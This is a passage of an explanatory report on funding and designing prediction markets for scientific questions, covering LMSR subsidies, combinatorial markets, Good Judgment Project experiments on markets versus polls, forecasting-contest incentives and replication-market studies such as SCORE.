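A sponsor can choose *b* to fit a budget. In *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Sun, Hanson and colleagues divide the largest acceptable loss by the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, so a maximum loss of $1,000 on a yes-or-no question allows a *b* of about $1,443. The LessWrong essay *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* instead bases *b* on the value of the answer. It treats *b* as a price, which should be higher for more important questions and which the sponsor may lower once some key information becomes public for free. Starting from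 the value of the answer seems better, since a budget spread evenly over many questions may leave each subsidy too small to be worth anyone's time.

The opening price also affects the cost. Hanson advised sponsors to set it according to their own beliefs, which minimises their expected loss. Suppose *b* is $100 and the sponsor starts an unlikely event at 5%. If 5% is right, the expected loss is at most $20, compared with up to $69 from a 50% start. But if the event happens and traders have predicted it, the sponsor can lose up to $300, which is more than the limit of *b* · ln *n* because that limit holds only when all outcomes start at the same price.

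The limit on the total loss does not determine when the sponsor loses the money, or at which prices. When news changes the true probability, the market maker's price is out of date until somebody trades, and that trader's profit is the sponsor's loss. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) derives pricing formulas that keep the expected rate of loss at a constant fraction of the market maker's current value, whatever the price. The sponsor can then choose when the losses fall by adding or withdrawing liquidity on a schedule. In one example, the sponsor expects to lose a quarter of its money in total. It expects to lose half of that amount by the midpoint under an even schedule, and two-thirds under a front-loaded one.

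A schedule of this kind would suit a ten-year scientific question on which the sponsor wants a good price early. But the model assumes that prices move gradually, and a single published experiment can move a price overnight. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) addresses the end of a market, when traders close to the source can profit by learning the outcome just before everyone else. Its market makers pay less for information as that information becomes less useful.

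A subsidy is most useful where traders are scarce. Once enough people trade, they quote prices to each other and the sponsor can stop paying. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that prediction markets with substantial trading now run on order books, and that Polymarket started with an automated market maker before switching to an order book. Smaller platforms still use automated market makers, although not always the LMSR. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that Manifold, a play-money site, uses a different formula that ordinary users find easier to understand.

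### One market for many linked questions

Scientific questions depend on each other, and an expert's most useful knowledge may be how they are linked. A combinatorial market lets people trade on combinations of questions as well as on single questions. Its market maker keeps a probability for every combination of answers.

Suppose current prices imply a 30% chance that a second laboratory confirms the superconductor, a 40% chance of a commercial magnet within ten years if it does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall price of the magnet contract is then 13 cents. If a physicist's trade raises the market's estimate of confirmation to 60%, the magnet price rises to 25 cents, although nobody has traded that contract.

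An engineer may know about magnets but have no opinion on whether the material is real. Starting from the original prices, the engineer can raise the chance of a magnet *given confirmation* from 40% to 60%. With *b* at $100, the engineer gains $40.55 if the confirmation and the magnet both happen, loses $40.55 if only the confirmation happens, and gets the money back if there is no confirmation. The 30% chance of confirmation doesn't change. Hanson proved that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which such a bet never changes the probability of the condition, so experts can bet on what they know without moving prices they know nothing about.

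These extra bets need not cost the sponsor more. *N* yes-or-no questions have 2^*N* combinations of answers, and a sponsor who runs one market over all of them can lose at most *b* · ln(2^*N*), which equals *N* · *b* · ln 2. Separate markets on the *N* questions with the same *b* have the same maximum total loss. If the sponsor already knows that some of the questions are linked and sets the starting prices to reflect this, the combined market has a lower expected cost than the separate ones.

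Computing the prices is harder. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, which Hanson thought was too many for the computers of 2003. Exact pricing is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast for every large case. Approximate prices are risky because a trader who finds a pattern in the errors could drain money from the sponsor.

Bayesian networks make many cases manageable. A Bayesian network is a map of which questions directly influence which others, and the market maker stores probabilities only for those links. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) report in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that they used this method to run live markets with 600 questions and simulate markets with over 10,000. On SciCast, their public market on science and technology, users could add new links but had to bet more to add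 ones that needed more computing.

Laskey and her co-authors' software also lets traders reuse money. Someone who pays $7 for a contract worth $10 if an event happens, and $3 for one worth $10 if it doesn't, is certain to get $10 back. A simple system would hold that $10 until the question resolves, while theirs lets the trader use it immediately. This ties up less money for people who trade on many related questions, but it doesn't help a trader with a single long-term bet.

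A newer method, *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026), learns the links between questions from the trades. It keeps one number for each question and one for each pair of questions, so 30 questions need 465 numbers instead of a billion. After each trade, the program adjusts these numbers, and all related prices move with them. The market maker's expected loss grows at most with the square of the number of questions. A full LMSR would cap the loss at a lower level, but nobody could compute its prices for a large set of questions without restricting the links between them. Because *ParlayMarket* keeps numbers only for single questions and pairs, it cannot represent a connection that appears only when three or more questions are taken together.

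Separate offers for each combination work poorly. In Rana and colleagues' sample of similarly sized Kalshi markets, the gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged 11.89 cents for combinations and 5.12 cents for single events. Shared pricing could help most where few people trade, because one informed trade would update the price of every linked question.

### Subsidising a market or buying the research

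A sponsor could also pay somebody directly to find the answer. The LessWrong essay *Prediction Markets aren't Magic* argues that this is often much cheaper. In its example, a market will pay out on one flip of a coin with an unknown bias, and anyone can pay to test the coin beforehand.

Suppose each test flip costs $1, everyone sees the earlier results, all biases are equally likely at the start, and the sponsor runs an LMSR with a *b* of $10,400. The first flip moves the fair price from 50 cents to 67 or 33, and whoever makes it can expect to gain about $589. Each later flip moves the price less, and the expected gain shrinks with the square of the number of flips. After about 70 flips, the expected gain from another is less than its $1 cost. By then, the sponsor expects to have paid about $1,900 for flips that cost $70. To double the number of flips, the sponsor would have to spend four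 times as much.

A $589 reward for a $1 flip would also start a race, and the traders may waste the difference trying to be first. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) models this problem. Suppose an answer is worth $1,500, finding it costs $500, and the first laboratory to report it gets the full $1,500. If three laboratories each spend $500 and are equally likely to win, each breaks even on average, but together they spend the full $1,500 that the answer is worth. A single laboratory would have spent only $500, leaving a net benefit of $1,000.

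The same reward scheme can also make traders wait. In another example from Schoenebeck and colleagues, an event starts with a probability of 2%, and each trader has a signal that is right 80% of the time. One signal barely changes such a low probability, and the third report earns the most, so a trader who expects to be first does better by waiting.

They propose two remedies. If the sponsor needs an answer by a fixed date, everyone reports in one batch and every honest reporter has the same expected reward. If the information loses value over time, the sponsor pays each person for what their report adds to that value, which removes the reason to wait. Financial exchanges have a related remedy, the batch auction, which treats all orders within a short interval as simultaneous. Aldridge warns that no new price can form between auctions. That is a drawback on a stock exchange, but people following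 a question about superconductors could probably wait a day for a new price.

These remedies reduce the waste, but they don't answer the main objection that a sponsor who knows which coin to flip can flip it more cheaply than a market can. The best reply is that sponsors often don't know whom to pay. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author named two advantages of markets: they give a wider range of people a reason to contribute, and they let others benefit from a conclusion while the research behind it stays private. A commenter added that a market can produce a consensus even among "liars and idiots", because they lose money when they are wrong. The author also accepts in the essay that markets do well where information is dispersed. For example, fifty researchers may each have heard how one replication attempt is going. Hiring all fifty would be awkward, and a sponsor who hired one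 would not know whether it was the right one.

Expensive experiments are different, as Hanson's neutrino story shows. The market put the chance of a high mass at 5%, and Gung Ho Labs could settle the question for $300,000. If the laboratory could trade only with an LMSR, and its experiment gave a definite answer, the sponsor would need a *b* of about $1.5 million for the laboratory to expect to break even. The laboratory would then receive about $4.5 million if the mass turned out high but only about $78,000 if it turned out low, so it would have a 95% chance of losing more than $220,000. Because the LMSR pays for changing a forecast, an experiment that will probably confirm what most people already believe is a gamble for whoever runs it, however useful the confirmation may be. A $300,000 grant would buy the same experiment without the gamble, and without committing the sponsor to a possible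 bill of $4.5 million.

The sponsor can also hire one forecaster and pay according to a scoring rule, which is an option between a grant and an open market. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) works out the cheapest contract that gets the forecaster to gather costly information when the sponsor cannot charge them for a bad forecast. This removes the need for a deposit, which was about $9,500 in the $2,000 example. The sponsor still has to guess how much the information costs to obtain. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies how to set bounded payments when only the forecaster knows that cost.

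## Experiments that compare markets, polls and tournaments

Theory cannot settle whether a sponsored market maker forecasts better than an order book when few people trade, or whether either beats asking people what they think. The simplest alternative to a market is a prediction poll, in which people state their probabilities and are scored for accuracy, and a formula combines their answers. Weather forecasters had used polls for decades, but researchers writing in Scientific American pointed out that nobody had run an experiment on polls of large crowds of non-experts. The US government gave them the chance to run one by sponsoring a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which people answered the same questions and competed on accuracy.

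### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how their group, the Good Judgment Project, won the first two seasons while running experiments on its own forecasters.

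The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Recruits needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were men (83%), and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. About 2,250 people started the first season. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first season and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. Accurate forecasters gained only a place on a leaderboard and the chance of promotion.

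A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed, and the project averaged their scores over the days the question was open. The project used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every outcome, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large as under the version described earlier. A perfect score is still 0, always answering 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

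The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone, in a team or in a prediction market. The most effective training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning online, but each still submitted their own forecasts. After the first season, the project named the top 2%, 60 people in all, "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12.

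| Average score of individuals, second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Because the assignment was random, the researchers could conclude that teamwork and training caused most of these improvements. The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret. They were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. They also didn't fall back towards the average in the second season, as they should have if luck had put them at the top in the first. But they worked with other strong forecasters and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams,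 so the experiment can't separate the effect of their skill from the effects of their teammates and their effort.

### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared the project's markets with its polls over two seasons and 261 events. The project had randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either markets or polls, and the comparison left out the superforecasters. The markets used order books and ranked traders by earnings, while the polls ranked people by Brier score.

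In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But when a more elaborate formula was used to combine the forecasts, polls in which people worked in teams were more accurate than the markets. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, told Penn Today that in theory markets should "always win" (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

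Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, explain how the formula works, using settings from the tournament's last season.

1. It drops old forecasts. For ordinary teams, it kept only the most recent 20% on each question.
2. It takes a weighted average. The forecaster with the best record counted about 16 times as much as the median one, and people who updated often or did well on the entry tests also counted for more.
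3. It pushes the average *p* away from 50%, replacing it with *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*), where *a* was 1.5. An average of 70% becomes 78%.

The last step makes sense because forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If several of them each reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence usually supports a higher figure.

The project tuned these settings on earlier seasons. A sponsor starting a poll with new forecasters has no track records to weight them by and no past questions to tune the formula on, and may have to use something close to the simple average, which was less accurate than the market. So the result favours polls for a sponsor who plans to ask the same people many questions, and markets for one who needs a forecast before anyone has a track record.

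The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions. Atanasov and his co-authors suggest that traders preferred to put their money and attention into questions that would resolve soon. Traders gave up no interest by tying up play money, but they had a limited supply of it, so they couldn't use what was tied up in a long question on other questions.

A sponsor can also combine a market with a poll. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared prices in a Good Judgment Project market with the probabilities that its traders reported when asked directly. Combining the two gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, so the prices had not fully captured what the traders knew. Outside geopolitics, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues) examined thousands of sporting and film events and found that polls and simple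 statistical models performed about as well as established markets.

### Order books against market makers

In the tournament's third season, the project tested whether Hanson's automated market maker, the LMSR, improves on an order book. It randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to an LMSR market, then added people partway through the season to bring each market to 750. Both groups traded on the same 147 questions. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money, and contracts paid $100. In the LMSR market, buying 100 contracts moved a price from $50 to about $60.

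Atanasov and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.211 for the LMSR market and 0.245 for the order book, a 14% improvement that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.024). The two markets had similar numbers of traders and orders, so higher participation does not explain the LMSR's better score. The LMSR's market maker could lose about $17,300 on a yes-or-no question, but this was play money and cost the project nothing.

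As Hanson had expected, the gap was largest where few people traded. The order book did worst relative to the LMSR on questions with fewer than 100 traders, while the two markets scored about the same on questions with many. The order book also did worse early in a question's life and almost caught up just before resolution. The link with the number of traders was weak (a correlation of 0.17), and because traders chose their own questions, unpopular questions may have differed in other ways. The order-book market had a median of 80 traders per question, far more than many scientific markets are likely to attract. The LMSR's advantage may be greater with five traders than with 80, but this experiment did not test that.

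### Choosing the forecasters

In the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to put 122 in an LMSR market, where they traded independently, and 139 in ten poll teams. It compared each group's forecasts on 136 questions with those of more than 400 ordinary forecasters using the same system.

| Brier score of the combined forecast | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
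| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll with the full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 21% on average. Using a poll instead of a market improved it by much less, and the difference between polls and markets could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Superforecasters and ordinary forecasters were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters did better because they were better at telling which events would happen and which would not.

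Their market prices were also too close to 50%. Atanasov and his co-authors corrected for this by applying the third step of the poll formula to the prices, with the milder setting used for superforecaster teams. The market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which closed most of its gap with the poll. Traders' caution may have kept the prices near 50%, so a similar correction, or a smaller subsidy, may help in other LMSR markets.

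The most encouraging result for small forecasting systems is that a forecast from 25 people with proven records can be better than one from 400 people without them. The simple average of all the superforecaster teams scored 0.166, well ahead of the ordinary teams with the full formula. Random pairs of these superforecaster teams, with only two or three dozen people, still averaged 0.176. But the superforecasters were unusually active, answering more than 70% of the questions and making over five forecasts on each.

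The superforecasters were not randomly assigned. Of the 107 who had already served in superforecaster teams, 85 chose to stay in polls, which may have helped the polls slightly. The superforecasters also knew they had been promoted and may have worked harder as a result. But teamwork can't explain why they did better in the market, since traders there worked alone.

Sponsors can find skilled forecasters through either polls or markets. Among ordinary forecasters, rankings carried over from one season to the next more reliably in polls (a correlation of 0.38) than in markets (0.20), where one large bet can decide a trader's rank. But people who qualified for superforecaster polls by reaching the top 2% in a market did as well in them as people who qualified through a poll.

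### Slow questions and unpaid crowds

Scientific questions differ from the tournament's, which covered geopolitics, economics and public health. The sponsors chose questions that would have clear answers soon, and the median question stayed open for 82 days. Traders who bet real money against an event that can't happen give up interest on that money until the question closes. At 4% a year, the lost interest could keep the price too high by less than one percentage point over 82 days, compared with 32 points over ten years. So the experiments hardly tested the effect of lost interest, which may be the main obstacle to markets on slow scientific questions.

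The method for finding skilled forecasters also depends on questions that resolve quickly. The project needed thousands of people and hundreds of resolved questions to identify its best forecasters. A sponsor interested in fusion power in 2045 could choose forecasters by their results on short-term questions, but would have to assume that the same skill carries over to long-term ones. Many scientific questions also require specialist knowledge, while the project's volunteers worked mainly from public news.

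A good average score is also weak evidence of how well someone forecasts unlikely disasters, because one surprise barely affects an average over 85 questions. For one of these questions, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

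Finally, the project paid people to take part. If 750 traders each earned the $250 participation payment, a season would cost $187,500, or about $1,300 for each of 147 questions, before staff and bonuses. A government agency can afford that, but the payments remove the problem that keeps most science markets small, which is getting anyone to trade.

### Real money and play money

All the project's markets used play money, which Hanson had suspected would weaken traders' incentives. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues tested this in *Prediction Markets* (2004), using 208 American football games from 2003. They compared TradeSports, an Irish exchange where people bet their own money, with NewsFutures, where people traded points and the players with the most points could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. They recorded the last price before noon on the day of each game.

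The two markets were almost equally accurate. Favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 cents and won 65.9% of the time. Those on NewsFutures averaged the equivalent of 65.6 cents and won 66.8% of the time. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with points. With 208 games, the test could have missed a true difference of about 0.03 in either direction.

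Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects of real money had cancelled out. It gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who became rich in other ways. On NewsFutures, traders could become rich only by predicting well, and some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance. If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to science. The researchers had chosen football partly because the media cover it so intensely that traders already know the relevant facts. On a scientific question, someone may have to spend weeks reading papers, so real money could matter more.

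Later evidence is mixed. In *Real-Money Vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy In Online Prediction Markets*, Deimer and Poblete (2010) studied iPredict, which offered both real-money and play-money contracts, so they could compare the two on a single platform. Across all events, the play-money contracts were slightly but not significantly more accurate. When the comparison was limited to contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The second comparison deserves more weight, because the first may only reflect easier play-money questions. *INCENTIVE AND ACCURACY ISSUES IN MOVIE PREDICTION MARKETS* (2012) reports no significant difference between real-money and play-money forecasts for 19 films, but a sample that small could reveal only a large difference.

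Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran NewsFutures, now runs Hypermind, a play-money market that has paid out €72,000 in prizes since 2014. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), he analysed 1,141 of its markets. On the one-sided Brier scale, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25, Hypermind scored 0.119 halfway through its markets' lives. Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151, after an adjustment for the mix of topics. The platforms shared very few questions, so the gap could reflect differences in difficulty, and Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three are roughly equally accurate. Only 4% of Hypermind's markets concerned science, technology or health, so the results can't show whether prizes this small would motivate people to research a difficult scientific question.

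Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, recently compared its superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money market, on decisions by four central banks. *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, with an average score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better). This fits the tournament's finding that skilled people matter more than the choice of system. But Good Judgment sells these forecasts, and daily forecasts of the same meeting are right or wrong together, so the evidence is much weaker than 1,756 forecasts would suggest.

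### Prizes that reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, but in many contests they want to finish first. Suppose Clara and David forecast one event, and whoever has the better Brier score wins the only prize. Clara thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects David to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she puts her chance of winning at 20%. If she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, so she puts her chance at 80%, even though exaggerating worsens her expected score.

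*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five place. A sponsor who wanted accurate probabilities would have paid for effort spent on outguessing other contestants.

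Exaggeration works less well when a contest has many questions, because a forecaster is unlikely to be lucky on all of them. In a comment on *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), a representative of the forecasting site Metaculus guessed that more than 20 questions would probably be enough. The article also describes other ways to improve a ranking without forecasting better, such as keeping useful information private or answering only easy questions. For example, on the one-sided scale, someone with an average score of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question where the true chance is between 10% and 90%.

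The Good Judgment Project partly addressed both problems. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the members of their group who had answered it, so avoiding hard questions brought no automatic advantage. The project ranked teams by their median member's score, which gave people a reason to share what they knew with teammates.

Some exaggeration may even help a sponsor who takes a simple average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which the average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones, because exaggeration partly makes the same correction as the formula's third step. But a sponsor with a good formula can make that correction without guessing how much each person exaggerated.

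Witkowski and his co-authors proved that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, so they pick the winner by lottery. With *n* forecasters and one event, each starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. That chance changes by 1/*n* times the difference between their score and the average score of the others, where a score is 1 minus the one-sided Brier score. Suppose Clara believes an event is 80% likely and her only rival forecasts 90%. If she also says 80%, her chance of the prize is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not, an average of 50.5% given her belief. If she says 95%, her average chance falls to 49.4%. She does best by reporting what she believes.

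This contest keeps forecasters honest, but luck almost decides the winner. Witkowski and his co-authors proved that, for two forecasters and one event, no other contest that keeps forecasters honest picks the more accurate one more often, under mild technical conditions. For contests with more events, they propose holding a separate lottery on each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This almost surely picks the best forecaster if there are enough events, and it keeps people honest as long as news about one event does not change their beliefs about another. That condition often fails in science, because one experiment can bear on many questions.

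The number of events needed can also be very large. Suppose that every event in a long contest has a true chance of 80%, and that Clara always forecasts 80% and David always forecasts 90%. The series of lotteries would need about 27,000 independent events to give Clara a 95% chance of winning. Ranking the two by total score would need about 170, provided that both stayed honest.

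## Markets on whether published studies replicate

In replication markets, people bet on whether a published finding will hold up when somebody repeats the study. These markets are better evidence of how well researchers forecast research than the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers about world events. In the 2010s, psychologists and economists began repeating published studies in large batches because they feared many of the results were flukes. Each batch gave prediction-market researchers dozens of scientific questions that would resolve soon and under the same rule.

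### One early market

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, 2015) opened markets on 44 studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology was repeating. The project drew these studies from 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (*Predicting replicability*, 2021) and Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 2021) describe how the markets worked.

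1. The organisers invited researchers through the email lists of the project and of the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing study plans and data. Those who joined ranged from graduate students to professors.
2. In a survey, each person stated the probability that each study would replicate.
3. Each trader then received $100 in tokens. A contract paid one token if the replication succeeded and nothing if it failed.
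4. An automated market maker using Hanson's logarithmic rule (LMSR) set the prices. Trading lasted two weeks, on 23 studies in November 2012 and on 21 more in October 2014. In 2012, 47 people traded, and in 2014, 45 did.
5. Laboratories repeated the studies, and the results settled the contracts. A replication counted as a success if it found an effect in the original direction with a *p*-value below 0.05. The *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there is no real effect.

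The tokens were worth $9,200 in all, or about $210 per study. Three Swedish foundations funded the research, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *Scientific betting may reveal research results*.

Gordon and colleagues compared market prices with survey answers for the 40 findings that had a price, a survey forecast and a finished replication. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets predicted 28 results correctly (70%) and the average survey answer predicted 23 correctly (58%). Only 15 of the 40 findings replicated, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been correct 25 times. The traders didn't know in advance that so few would replicate, and their average price was 56 cents.

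These contracts paid out on the result of a replication, which can fail even when the effect is real. The replications had enough participants for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. If the true effect was only half that size, the chance of success fell to about 37%, so a trader who was certain of this should have paid no more than 37 cents. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects. Later projects used larger samples to reduce this problem.

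### Four projects together

Gordon and colleagues pooled this project with three others of nearly the same design, except that traders in the later ones received $50 each. One covered experimental economics, and another covered social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. The third, Many Labs 2, had teams at many sites repeat each psychology study.

| Project | Findings | Traders | Held up | Markets right | Surveys right |
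|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 47 and 45 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 97 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 78 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* experiments | 21 | 92 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets were right about seven more findings than the surveys, but chance could easily produce that gap (*p* = 0.29). They look better when measured by the average distance between forecast and outcome, which uses the whole probability. That distance was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey averages, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply Brier scores of about 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys (lower is better).

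The markets did better largely because their forecasts were further from 50% than the survey averages. A sponsor can get such forecasts from a survey without opening a market. When Gordon and colleagues used the share of respondents who thought replication more likely than not as the forecast, instead of the average probability, the survey's error fell to 0.39, almost level with the markets'. The Good Judgment Project's formula for combining polls similarly pushes averages away from 50%.

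Researchers were too optimistic in both systems. The average price was 63 cents, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents, 28 failed to replicate, but so did about a third of those priced above 50 cents.

Prices became useful quickly. Each finding attracted 76 trades on average, and about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy came within the first hour. By the end of the first week, 90% of it had occurred, and after that prices fluctuated without becoming more accurate. A dozen days of trading was longer than necessary, as one would expect when all the evidence is already published and no more appears before the replication.

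Much of that evidence may be the original *p*-value. Of the findings with an original *p*-value of 0.005 or lower, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been correct for 73% of the findings, as often as the markets were. This rule can be applied without traders, tokens or a survey. Market prices may still add information, because they can distinguish between findings with similar *p*-values, but a market has to beat this rule to be worth running.

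### Forecasting thousands of claims and checking a few

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted forecasts on a much larger scale. The Defense Department uses social science in its plans and had no quick way to tell which findings were reliable. In 2019 DARPA started the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme, which collected forecasts on about 3,000 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, expected only about 5% of the claims in these papers to be tested by replication.

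If 95% of contracts never resolve, traders have a reason to concentrate on claims they expect somebody to check. The team that ran SCORE's markets, also called Replication Markets, planned to raise the payouts to compensate. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, explain that the payoff on a checked claim should be divided by the probability that the sponsor would check it. With a 5% chance of a check, a winning contract pays $20 instead of $1, and contracts on unchecked claims pay nothing. A trader who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of replicating can expect 0.05 × 0.7 × $20 = 70 cents from a contract, the same as if the check were certain. But the trader has a 96.5% chance of getting nothing. People who dislike risk may not want to trade on those terms, just as they may not want to enter the lottery Hanson proposed for paying judges.

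The replications also took about a year, and Liu and colleagues feared that people would lose interest before then. They therefore gave monthly prizes for survey answers, using a surrogate scoring rule that can be applied before the replication results are known. The rule derives a provisional result for each claim from other participants' forecasts, estimates how often such results are wrong, and corrects the Brier score for that error rate.

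Suppose provisional verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, in both directions. A forecast of 70% has an ordinary Brier score of 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it doesn't. The corrected score is

- (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.04 if the provisional verdict is success
- (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.62 if the provisional verdict is failure

If the claim would replicate, the forecaster has an 80% chance of getting −0.04 and a 20% chance of getting 0.62. That averages 0.09, the same as the ordinary Brier score, so forecasters still do best on average by reporting what they believe. But the method depends on estimating the error rates correctly. If most participants share a mistaken belief about some kind of study, the provisional verdicts will probably reflect it, and the people who know better, whom Hanson most wanted to reward, will lose prizes.

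Before forecasting individual claims, the team asked about overall replication rates. Gordon and his co-authors report that 217 people made at least one trade on 12 such questions, with $4,320 in prizes to be paid after the replications. The average survey answer for the whole programme was 49%, and the market price was slightly lower. Of the 164 papers that SCORE teams tried to replicate, 49% held up, according to Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Earlier projects had found about the same rate, so participants could have looked this answer up. The forecast of the overall rate was still more accurate than the average price on individual findings in the four earlier projects, which was too high. This suggests that a sponsor should ask about the overall rate separately and use the answer to correct the individual forecasts.

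SCORE's other group of human forecasters, the repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne, used discussion instead of trading. Each participant read a paper, privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that its claim would replicate, and explained their reasons. Participants then saw each other's answers, discussed them online and privately revised their estimates. The project combined the revised estimates with a formula.

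SCORE's results appeared in April 2026. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both groups' forecasts with the outcomes of 37 replications.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the right side of 50%, median (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |
| AUC, median (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |

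The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen study that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen study that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both groups ranked such pairs correctly about three times in four. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged, so it can't be used to detect the over-optimism of the earlier markets.

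The ranges appear to reflect different ways of combining the same forecasts. At best, Replication Markets was right 76% of the time and repliCATS 78%. (The Center for Open Science's press release seems to swap these two figures.) With 37 replications, the difference between 73% and 68% amounts to two studies, so the comparison can't establish which method is better. The 73% figure itself has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The evidence for the forecasts' accuracy comes from about 1% of the roughly 3,000 papers they cover.

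### Harder questions

Both SCORE groups also forecast whether claims from 100 early COVID-19 papers that had not yet passed peer review would replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compares their forecasts with 29 replications, of which 19 succeeded, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time.

| Method in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) | Correct |
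|---|---|
| Experienced researchers, after discussion | 61% |
| Undergraduates, after discussion | 69% |
| Final market price | 69% |
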